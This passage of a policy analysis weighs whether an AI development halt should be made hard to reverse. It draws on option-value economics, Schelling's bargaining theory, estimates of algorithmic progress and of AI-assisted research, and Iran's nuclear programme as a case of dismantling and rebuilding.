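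Some of the companies' own staff agree. In July, 1,095 employees signed an open letter calling for the ability to pace frontier development. They made up about 4 percent of the combined workforce, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). Mowshowitz wrote that until the attack on Hugging Face he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, because the tools were poor and it was too early. He still wanted preparations to begin, so that the option would exist.

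### If the halt turns out to be a mistake

Delay has a downside even when everyone obeys. Carlsmith discusses a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered only the interests of people alive today. Safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, might greatly lengthen their lives, but some of them die each year it is delayed. On this reasoning, another year of restraint is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger from superintelligence by more than people's risk of dying during that year. Bostrom concluded that a slowdown should last a few years at most. Even a starting risk of 99 percent does not change this conclusion much, because it depends on how fast the risk falls.

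Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and accepts longer delays. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at roughly 0.1 percent. By those figures, another year of restraint is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects researchers to achieve yearly reductions of that size for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

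Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first year of a halt lowers the risk by 5 points and each later year lowers it by half as much as the year before. The gain falls below 0.75 points in the fourth year, so people who care only about the present generation would want to resume after three years. It falls below 0.1 points in the seventh, so people who care mainly about humanity's survival would want to resume after six. Nobody can know the real rate in advance, so nobody can choose the right length for the halt at the start.

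Carlsmith therefore objects to advocates who would lift a halt only after a formal proof of safety or a near-total consensus. Barnett and Scher also set a high standard, since they want the halt to last until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophe. But they recognise that false alarms could be harmful, and they leave open how to balance stopping too often against stopping too late. A false alarm would delay AI development by weeks if the chips are still in place, but perhaps by a decade if governments have closed the factories.

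### Research needs models and chips

Restraint is supposed to allow more time for safety research. Carlsmith expects AI systems to do most of that research, because the human specialists are few and slow. This would require capable models and enough chips to run them, so a halt that destroyed both would allow more time for the research but remove the best means of doing it.

Anthropic published an early test of automated safety research in April 2026. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were expected to fall between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen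 the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

The agents needed only an existing strong model and a modest amount of computing. The experiment therefore supports keeping models and chips, but gives little reason to oppose a ban on larger training runs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the underlying plan. They doubt that people at their present level of intelligence can solve the problem, with or without AI help, and would use the time to make people smarter first. Carlsmith thinks biological methods of doing this would take more than a decade, longer than he expects restraint to last. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, scrapping the chips would do little harm to safety research.

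### Influence over those who continue

A developer that has stopped AI development but could resume within a month can still influence its rivals, by offering to stay out if they slow down too and threatening to return if they do not. It loses this leverage once it has sold its chips and lost its staff. If the careful developers leave, the least cautious ones set the pace, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge to pause.

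Carlsmith has the same worry about countries. If only democracies restrained themselves, authoritarian governments might gain a lasting military and economic advantage. He thinks people concerned with AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that this could be a real trade-off. Some restraint would avoid it by stopping everyone where they are, but he expects that in practice the leading country would often lose part of its lead.

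This argument is easy to abuse, since every developer can tell itself that the others are worse. Nobody seems to have measured how much safer other companies become because a careful one stays at the frontier. Carlsmith notes that a company that drops out could still help by putting more of its resources into safety research and sharing the results with everyone.

### Power that outlasts the danger

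Carlsmith sees little danger in a national regulator that approves or forbids new models. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise approve models without building them. Rival states have no neutral body to take that role. To approve a new model, evaluators have to read the developer's safety case, the documented argument that the model is safe. Foreign evaluators could pass on the secrets it contains, as inspectors could under the MIRI draft.

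States could avoid that problem by approving nothing, but then the halt could end only when somebody broke it. They could also pool their work in one international project, which would concentrate power over AI in one place. Either choice makes it hard to end restraint well. Anyone who wants governments to be able to lift a halt safely therefore has to design the approval process before the halt begins. Carlsmith mentions AI-assisted evaluation and more neutral evaluators as possible solutions but does not claim either works yet.

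*Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), from the internet policy research group Internet Governance Project, argues that governments complying with a pause could not enforce it on powerful states that refused. It also argues that a pause that did work would involve "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide. Carlsmith thinks checking large clusters is tolerable but finds the surveillance needed to stop research on better methods much scarier.

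Barnett and Scher partly accept this objection. They compare four possible futures and rate a coordinated halt as low in risk of losing control of AI, misuse and war, but medium in risk of locking in a harmful political order. They still prefer it because they think an international off switch is less open to abuse than one country's dominance. Carlsmith points out that unrestrained development can also concentrate power in a few companies or one government. A halt could allow time to build protections against that, but the political situation could also get worse in the meantime.

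### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows what it is worth. If people can learn more about its value later, keeping it has an extra benefit that a comparison of today's expected values leaves out. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value, or loosely option value, and a decision-maker loses it by closing off a choice too early.

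Suppose that a dam built now would be worth 10, and a dam built next year 8. The untouched valley is worth either 16 or nothing, with equal chances, and a year of study will show which. If the government had to choose today, the dam would be worth more, at 10 against an average of 8 for the valley. If it waits for the study, it can keep the valley if it proves valuable and build the dam otherwise, which is worth 12 on average. Without the study, waiting would be worth only 8, so the option value is 4.

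Option value is a reason to delay building open-weight models, which nobody can recall, and superintelligence, which people may be unable to undo. It is equally a reason not to restrain AI by destroying things that take a decade to replace. The act that would take longest to reverse deserves the most caution, and a short halt is easier to reverse than building these systems or destroying those things.

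Waiting has value only if people learn something. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that delay gains nothing when more information cannot resolve the uncertainty. A halt that also banned the research needed to judge AI's safety would keep open the option to proceed but teach people little about whether to use it. The essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that delay can reduce an action's benefits or cause people to miss the chance to act. The option to halt may also expire, because it depends on chips coming from a small number of suppliers. MIRI warns that controlling chips will become much less promising if that supply chain expands before controls are in place.

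### When fewer options help

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up choices. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he formed the idea as a student and then saw it "evidenced continually in practice" during years of negotiating over foreign aid.

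Unlike the buyer, who binds himself to hold out for more, a developer that destroys its chips binds itself to give something up. That helps with a rival only if the rival would also rather stop as long as others do. Carlsmith believes the United States and China could be in this situation. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your side builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the other side does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Each side should then hold back if it expects the other to, and race otherwise.

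Suppose the other side is 50 percent likely to hold back if your side remains free to resume, and your side would win any race. The risk is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 percent. If your side binds itself permanently, the risk when the other side rushes is 60 percent, so binding lowers the overall risk only if it makes the other side more than 60 percent likely to hold back. If the other side doesn't notice the commitment, it is still 50 percent likely to hold back, and the overall risk rises to 35 percent. Schelling made the same point about his house buyer, calling a commitment that the seller cannot see "a needless surrender of flexibility".

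A pledge that lapses when the other side breaks its own does better because your side can still respond. If it makes the other side 60 percent likely to hold back, the risk falls to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26 percent. But conditional pledges can also block agreement. Schelling warned that two parties can commit themselves to incompatible positions. If American law forbade any agreement without inspections and Chinese law forbade inspections, the two governments could not reach a deal even if both wanted one.

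Binding can also protect a developer against its own later weakness. For that purpose nobody else has to know about it.

### A worked example

Suppose the leading developers have all agreed to stop for five years and are deciding whether to make the halt hard to undo. Binding pays when

p × H > q × C

Here p is the chance that they would give way to pressure without binding, and H is the harm that binding avoids in that case. The variable q is the chance that they will want to resume for a good reason, and C is the loss if they can't. All the numbers in the table are invented, and H and C use the same arbitrary units.

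| Case | p | H | q | C | p × H | q × C | Does binding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All leading developers, five years | 30% | 100 | 40% | 50 | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| One developer alone, five years | 30% | 20 | 40% | 50 | 6 | 20 | No |
| All, two years | 20% | 100 | 15% | 20 | 20 | 3 | Yes |
| All, ten years | 45% | 100 | 70% | 80 | 45 | 56 | No |

In the first case, the answer changes if p falls below 20 percent, H falls below 67, q rises above 60 percent, or C rises above 75. H, the harm avoided, is the input most likely to change the answer, because it depends on what everyone else does. A developer that stops alone prevents little harm if its competitors build the same system anyway. With H at 20, binding has no net benefit even for a developer that is certain to give way. Over ten years, the pressure to give way grows, but so do the chance of learning that the halt was wrong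 and the loss from being stuck with it.

A MIRI researcher would object that H should be in the thousands, since resuming could kill everyone. Binding would then be worthwhile for almost any p. But being unable to resume could be just as bad if it led to permanent authoritarian rule or a catastrophe that safe AI would have prevented. Much of the disagreement is about whether to include those outcomes in C, and at what probability.

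The two kinds of resumption are also hard to tell apart, because a developer under pressure will nearly always have a plausible reason to resume. Anthropic would count the end of its pledge towards q, while its critics would count it towards p.

Real mechanisms are also less than absolute. Let s be the share of bad resumptions that a mechanism prevents, and r the share of good ones. Binding then pays when

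s × p × H > r × q × C

A lock that fails half the time in both situations halves the gain but leaves the answer unchanged. A better design would stop most bad resumptions and let most good ones through.

### Designs between a promise and a point of no return

A time limit is the simplest such design. Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses, which end an institution's powers on a set date, to keep it from entrenching itself. Two nuclear treaties had such limits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with a term of 25 years, after which its members made it permanent. New START, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011 and allowed a single extension of up to five years, which ended in February 2026.

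The default at the end of a halt's term matters as much as the term's length. Any single member can end a halt that lapses without unanimous renewal, or prolong one that continues until every member agrees to stop. Developers who know the end date can also collect data and buy better chips in advance, then start a burst of large training runs when the halt ends. Governments could reduce that risk by raising the permitted amount of computing in steps.

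Another possibility is to bind developers until a stated condition holds, such as an independent finding that a safety method works or proof that a rival has broken the agreement. Carlsmith imagines standards that apply again at each new level of capability, with room to adjust them if unapproved projects catch up. It is hard to write conditions that still make sense years later, as Anthropic's inconclusive tests showed. Somebody would have to interpret the conditions as well as check them.

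That role could go to several key-holders who vote on release. Suppose that each of them, judging independently, approves 80 percent of the good requests to resume and 20 percent of the bad ones. Applied to the developer that stops alone, for which absolute binding did not pay, these invented figures give:

| Who must approve | Bad resumptions prevented | Good resumptions prevented | Harm avoided | Cost incurred |
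|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can release | 100% | 100% | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| One holder | 80% | 20% | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Three of five | 94% | 6% | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| All five | Nearly 100% | 67% | 6.0 | 13.4 |

Requiring a majority of five holders works much better than relying on one person, and better than requiring unanimity, which blocks two-thirds of the good requests. The advantage depends on the holders being independent. If the same government appoints all five, or the same investors lobby them, they will tend to make the same mistakes and may do no better than one person.

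Key-holders could also be bought off, as could the charity that stands to receive a developer's deposit. Schelling noted that spreading a promise over many people makes it more expensive to buy them all out. He also imagined institutions that would take on such commitments as a business and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. Such an institution would be hard to bribe, but it would be just as hard to persuade with good evidence, unless its contract defined in advance what evidence would count.

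Governments can also proceed in stages, starting with the steps that are cheapest and easiest to undo. They could register chips and build ways to verify a halt while development continues, then limit large training runs, and later move chips and encrypted model weights into custody. They would scrap chips, delete the last copies of models and close factories only at the end, if at all. Barnett and Scher ask what a minimum version of the Off Switch would look like, perhaps one that works only inside the United States, and which parts governments must build long before they need them.

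If governments introduce restraint in stages, politicians may complete the easy ones and then stop. Public support for drastic measures could peak in the weeks after an accident and fade before the next stage is due. Governments could agree beforehand which events would trigger each stage, so that the decision did not depend on the mood at the time. They would still need someone they all trusted to declare that the event had happened.

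## How fast better methods, AI researchers and rivals shorten resumption time

The dispute over whether to make restraint hard to reverse depends partly on how long the resulting delay would last. If better methods reduce the computing that a training run requires, the delay from selling or scrapping chips shrinks, although the owner has already borne the full cost. Someone who expects this to happen quickly may conclude that destroying chips is a waste, or that governments have to restrict research as well as chips.

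### What the estimates measure

Researchers express gains in algorithmic efficiency as a yearly factor. If efficiency triples each year, a developer needs a third of the computing to reach the same capability after one year and a ninth after two.

The figure of three comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected more than 200 test results of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard bodies of text. The computing needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The study covers only pretraining and ends before developers began using reinforcement learning to make models reason at length. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the figure with Amodei's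 guess of about four times a year and an estimate of about three from the prices of open models.

The study's first author, Anson Ho, later tried another method with colleagues at Google DeepMind and at Epoch AI, an organisation that collects data on AI progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score, C. They then assumed that

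C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with more computing, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama, because the models in a family share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The computing needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

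Only twelve models determine k, and because k is in an exponent, small errors in it greatly change the estimate of progress. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of about four, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives about 20. The full range runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

The highest estimate, 16 to 60 times a year, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Its author, Aaron Scher, also worked on the draft treaty. For each of a series of score levels on an index that averages ten tests, he picked out the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by about 60 on an average that gives more weight to the levels with better data.

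One pair of models makes the result plausible. About seven and a half months after releasing a much larger Qwen2.5 model, Alibaba released a small Qwen3 model that scored higher with about a tenth of the training computing. But the factors for single score levels range from two to about 30,000. The steepest line begins with xAI's Grok 3, whose level Anthropic matched a week later with far less computing, although methods had not improved tenfold in that week. Dropping Grok 3 changes the overall result only modestly. In the comments on the full post on the forum LessWrong, a critic who considered the method unreliable still agreed that a threefold yearly gain is too low an estimate for catching up. Scher forecasts a factor of 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

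The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study measures how fast pretraining improved, while the 2025 studies also include gains from later stages of training. Scher includes models that learned from the outputs of stronger ones, which Epoch's main estimate leaves out. He therefore measures how fast a follower can repeat what a leader has done, as a developer does when it returns to its old level after a pause. His figure is more relevant to that developer as long as it has strong models to learn from, and an agreement that deleted them would leave it with less to copy.

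In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho reviews the evidence, and his best guess is that methods improve by a factor of ten a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. He accepts that the 2024 study could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was, because it treated every developer's methods as equally good at any given time. A factor of three is therefore a cautious assumption for a follower, but it could still be too high.

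### How a delay decays

A developer that sold 90 percent of the baseline cluster and rented nothing would need about 1,157 days to repeat the baseline run on its last 10,000 chips. If methods improve threefold a year and it starts two years from now, it needs

1,157 / 3² ≈ 129 days

which is close to the 116 days that the full cluster needs today. Two years of research, most of it by other people, would have replaced the 90,000 chips.

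The same calculation applies to the clusters of 16 chips that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored. The table includes lower rates, which may apply if computing stops growing.

| Improvement per year | 10,000 chips, starting in two years | 16 chips, starting in seven years | 16 chips, starting in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,157 days | 1,980 years | 1,980 years |
| 1.5 times | 514 days | 116 years | 34 years |
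| 2.2 times | 239 days | 8 years | 9 months |
| 3 times | 129 days | 11 months | 12 days |
| 6 times | 32 days | 3 days | 17 minutes |

The 17-minute figure is not credible, because sixteen chips may not have enough memory to train a frontier-size model and no one knows whether a rate of six, or even three, can last a decade. The table is more useful for the next few years, when any rate above two removes most of the delay for a developer with 10,000 chips.

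A developer that wants to resume today can also use the decay, by waiting for better methods before it starts. If it waits t years, the total time in days is

365 × t + 1,157 / 3^t

The developer finishes soonest by waiting about 14 months and then training for 11, which takes about 747 days in total. Selling 90 percent of the cluster therefore adds about 21 months to resumption time at this rate, compared with 34 months in the earlier calculation, which held methods constant. For the owner of 16 chips, the fastest plan takes about eight years, almost all of it waiting.

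Chips also become easier to replace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year. At that rate, capacity would be about eleven times as large after two years, and a developer replacing its 90,000 chips would need a much smaller share of the supply. An agreement that capped chip production would prevent this.

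### Whether methods improve without chips

All of this assumes that methods keep improving while restraint lasts. People who favour removing chips reply that researchers also need chips to find better methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training runs of its models, and the rest for experiments and runs that never became products. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. Ho adds that many ideas look good in small tests but fail in large ones, so a developer without a large cluster may be unable to tell which of its ideas work.

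*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best experimental evidence for this reply. The 2024 study implied that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, removed the main innovations of that period one at a time, and measured how much computing each saved. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten. Even with others from the literature, they could account for an efficiency gain of less than a factor of 100 at small scale, or about 1.5 times a year.

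Most of the remaining gain depends on scale. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, replaced the older LSTM. In Ho's reading of results from Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing than the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3×10^16. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to this change and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. They conclude that steadily rising computing budgets may explain most of what looked like a steady stream of inventions.

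If that is right, a worldwide limit on chips would slow the decay considerably, because nobody could reach the scale at which the next such gain appears. With a gain of 1.5 times a year, the developer with 10,000 chips would still need 514 days after two years, and the owner of 16 chips would still need over a century after seven. Small clusters could still benefit from better methods, though. Sixteen H100-equivalents perform about 2.5×10^23 useful operations in a year, far more than the small models in these experiments used. Ho calculates an average gain of about 2.2 times a year at roughly that scale. At that rate, sixteen chips could repeat the baseline run in nine months if their owner started ten years from now.

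Gundlach and colleagues' evidence is also limited, because they trained with fewer than 10^18 operations and extrapolated to 10^23, and they did not test improvements in data or in the later stages of training. Ho thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, since capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He cites an early language model that reached 97 percent of a larger model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute by learning from the larger model's answers. Cleaning text and generating examples may need fewer chips than testing a new type of network, so a limit on chips would probably slow data improvements less.

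MIRI's drafters would restrict AI research itself rather than rely on the chip limit to slow it. Steady gains in methods would eventually make even consumer computers a concern, and Scher and colleagues add that progress sometimes comes in jumps. The 2024 study estimates that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. A jump of that size would shorten the 1,157-day run to 161 days, and inspectors might get no warning. Researchers might also find a way to build AI with little computing. The drafters say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but necessary in this case.

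Their argument is strongest for the jumps, which no schedule of shrinking limits could anticipate. For the steady gains, it depends on how many countries join. If a few developers stop alone, their rivals keep running large experiments, and the paused developers learn much of what the rivals find through papers, open models and new employees. If nearly everyone with a large cluster stops, the remaining researchers have few places to test an idea. MIRI expects that a state that has few chips and stays outside the treaty would need many years of research to make up for the coalition's hardware advantage, but gives no calculation.

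### AI systems as research staff

Better methods could also arrive faster if AI systems do more of the research. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), AI may take over this work relatively early because much of it is ordinary engineering.

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, tried to calculate whether AI already speeds up its own development enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. Better methods make models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find better methods. The loop sustains itself, with no growth in staff or chips, if

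(return to research) × r × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They set it to one because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. A model gains 6.5 points on Epoch's capability index when its effective computing grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The extra research effort that each point brings, r, is unknown and would have to exceed 15 percent.

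To estimate r, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed AI gave researchers no real help when Sonnet came out in February 2025. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, well short of 15 percent, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overstated the gain. They add that the figure appears to be rising.

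The conclusion is less secure than the gap suggests, because it depends on the disputed efficiency estimate. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the return to research is ln(10) / ln(3), or about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would exceed it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return and raise the threshold.

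Other measures are clearer evidence that AI use is rising than that research is getting faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model made a better choice than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025.

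The earlier example of a developer that has disbanded its team assumed that AI let 15 people do the work of a core team of 150. If AI made each person only four times as productive, the developer would need 38. Technical workers whom METR surveyed reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, at which the developer would need 75 to 107 people. In both cases it could rehire faster than if it needed all 150, but it would still have to find several dozen skilled people.

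How much AI models shorten a restart depends as much on the kind of work as on the amount. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a piece of code, but often fail at complex debugging. A restart would mostly repeat known methods, which suits the models. Working out why a large run has gone wrong is closer to debugging, and a developer loses that skill when its team disbands. AI researchers also need chips, so a developer that keeps its models but gives up most of its cluster can run fewer AI researchers and has less computing power to test their ideas.

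### How soon rivals catch up

When one developer or country stops, others soon reach its level. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. These estimates cover only the time needed to reach the level at which the others stopped, and going from there to superintelligence would take an unknown further time.

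The capability scores in the 2025 Epoch paper support the same conclusion for companies. The ten best models, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, scored within about 0.2 points of one another, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 points a year. At that rate, the tenth-best model was less than five months behind the best. A careful developer that leaves the frontier without an agreement therefore delays it by a few months at most.

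Rivals' progress can shorten or lengthen the time a developer needs to resume after stopping. Suppose a developer deletes its models, keeps 10,000 chips and stops alone for two years. Retraining to its old level would take 129 days at the threefold rate, but it might not need to train at all. If open-weight models stay six to eight months behind the best closed ones, as estimated earlier, they would have passed the developer's old level more than a year before it returned. It could download one and be back within days if it had enough chips to run it.

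Reaching the frontier would be much harder. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the computing used in leading training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, leading runs would use 16 to 25 times as much computing after two years, and a run 16 times the size of the baseline would take the developer's 10,000 chips more than 50 years. Ho notes that recent growth may have been slower, but the developer would still need more chips. Its best plan would be to continue training from a downloaded model, which would leave it six to eight months behind the leaders instead of two years. Destroying its own models and methods would thus have removed the developer from the frontier without keeping it far from dangerous capabilities.

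A worldwide halt removes both effects, because nobody moves the frontier past the old level and nobody publishes a stronger model for others to download. Resumption time then shrinks only through research on small clusters and in secret. How long an irreversible step delays resumption, and how much harm it prevents, therefore depend on whether one developer or all of them take it.

### What would settle it

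Much of the missing evidence is inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues list what they could share without giving away their methods, including:

- the training compute of their models since 2024, without which nobody can estimate recent efficiency gains well;
- how they divide research spending among staff, experiments, data and AI agents;
- the share of technical advances that AI systems produce.

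The most useful measurement for the dispute over removing chips would be how fast a team improves its methods when its computing stays fixed. A company could randomly assign staff and experimental computing to teams and compare their progress, though Cunningham and colleagues consider this expensive. At less expense, it could ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, twice the computing, or both. If teams with a tenth of the usual computing still improved their methods nearly threefold a year, even a worldwide halt would, within two or three years, lose most of the delay gained by removing chips, unless it also restricted research. If their methods improved only 1.5-fold a year, the halt would keep more than half of that delay after one year and two-fifths after two.

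Gundlach and colleagues' experiments also need repeating with far more computing, newer data and later training stages. To measure AI's contribution, an experiment could randomly assign researchers models of different generations and test whether each point on Epoch's index is worth closer to 7 percent or 15 percent.

On 29 September 2025, DeepSeek released a model that scored just above 65 on the index Scher used and took about 3.8×10^24 operations to train. Scher predicted that within a year somebody would reach 65 with about 1.9×10^23 operations, a twentieth as many, and his critic predicted about 3×10^23. The forecast is now due, and if every model that reached 65 in that time needed more than 10^24 operations, the high estimates of catching up would look much weaker.

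## Do dismantled weapons programmes stay dismantled?

The two views also differ over what keeps a party from resuming. People who want to destroy chips expect the time and expense of rebuilding to deter most governments and companies. People who want restraint to stay reversible tend to think that physical obstacles only slow down a party that wants to resume, and that restraint lasts when the motive disappears, institutions change or other countries keep up the pressure. Nobody has dismantled a frontier AI programme, so the evidence comes from nuclear ones. Iran's is the best measured, because inspectors recorded how it shrank and grew back. South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them up.

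### What Iran gave up in 2015

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. By January 2016, when the sanctions ended, it had taken three physical steps:

- It cut its installed centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104, of which only 5,060 could enrich. It put the others in storage under IAEA seals and cameras.
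- It shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. From then on it could keep 300 kilograms of uranium gas, containing 203 kilograms of uranium, at no more than 3.67 percent enrichment.
- It removed the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium for bombs, and filled the core's tubes with concrete.

American officials estimated that the limits on uranium and centrifuges lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. The extra time can be roughly calculated from the enrichment work required, which engineers measure in separative work units. Making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, takes about 4,800 units from natural uranium but only about 1,300 from uranium already enriched to 3.67 percent. Before the deal, Iran was running about 10,000 centrifuges of its oldest type, each doing about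 0.9 units a year.

| Starting material | Centrifuges | Work left (units) | Time to one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of 3.67 percent uranium | 10,000 | 1,310 | 53 days |
| Plenty of 3.67 percent uranium | 5,060 | 1,310 | 105 days |
| 203 kg of 3.67 percent uranium | 10,000 | 3,880 | 157 days |
| 203 kg of 3.67 percent uranium (the deal) | 5,060 | 3,880 | 311 days |
| 42 kg of 60 percent uranium | 5,060 | 60 | 5 days |

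The official estimates are somewhat longer, probably because Iran would also have needed time to reconnect its machines. Shipping out the uranium added more time than removing the centrifuges, and the two steps together added more than the sum of their separate effects. The last row shows how much the deal depended on the stock staying small and weakly enriched. With 42 kilograms of 60 percent uranium, the centrifuges Iran was allowed to keep would have needed less than a week.

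### What Iran undid first

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits for another year while European governments tried to make up for the lost trade. From May 2019 it broke them one after another and announced each breach.

| Limit | What Iran had to do | How long it took |
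|---|---|---|
| No enrichment above 3.67 percent | Run its centrifuges differently | About a day, in July 2019 |
| No enrichment at the Fordow plant | Feed uranium into machines already there | Days, in November 2019 |
| No more than 300 kg of uranium gas | Enrich faster and keep the product | About eight weeks, by July 2019 |
| Fewer and older centrifuges | Reinstall machines and build better ones | Months for the first, years for thousands |
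| No core in the Arak reactor | Build and install a new core | Not done by June 2025, when Israel bombed the site |

Iran first abandoned the limits that only required it to refrain from something. An AI pause that only withholds permission is similar, because management can restore permission in an afternoon. Iran needed years to build up its stockpile and install thousands of advanced centrifuges, though these had much more enrichment capacity than the ones it had removed. The deal had let it test small numbers of the newer models, the best of which had roughly five times the capacity of the oldest.

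Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, had fallen from about 12 months to about 12 days. The drop took less than four years.

Filling the Arak reactor core with concrete was the only physical step that Iran never reversed, but the concrete may not be the main reason. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said in 2019 that it had secretly bought replacement tubes. Iran also had a quicker route to a bomb through uranium, so it had little reason to rush to restore a reactor that would have drawn attention.

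### Iran after the bombing

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. They attacked Iran again in a war that began on 28 February 2026. The attacks damaged far more equipment than Iran had ever agreed to give up, but they ended nearly all inspections. Before June 2025 inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In November 2026 inspectors still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms of lower-enriched material.

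IAEA head Rafael Grossi believes that most of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent is still at Isfahan. The Korea Herald's *Grossi* describes a satellite image of a truck taking 18 blue containers into a tunnel there four days before the first attack. Iran had just declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began. As of November, the IAEA did not know exactly where that plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

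Diplomacy has not restored inspections. In June 2026 the two presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its stock with IAEA supervision, and both Iran and the IAEA said no enrichment was under way, as NDTV's *"Going To Happen"* reported. Inspectors have since seen only the Bushehr power plant, in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That month the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

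The legal framework is also in dispute. European governments used the 2015 deal's "snapback" clause to restore UN sanctions in September 2025, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran maintains that the UN resolution endorsing the deal expired that October and that nobody may report on it any more, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026).

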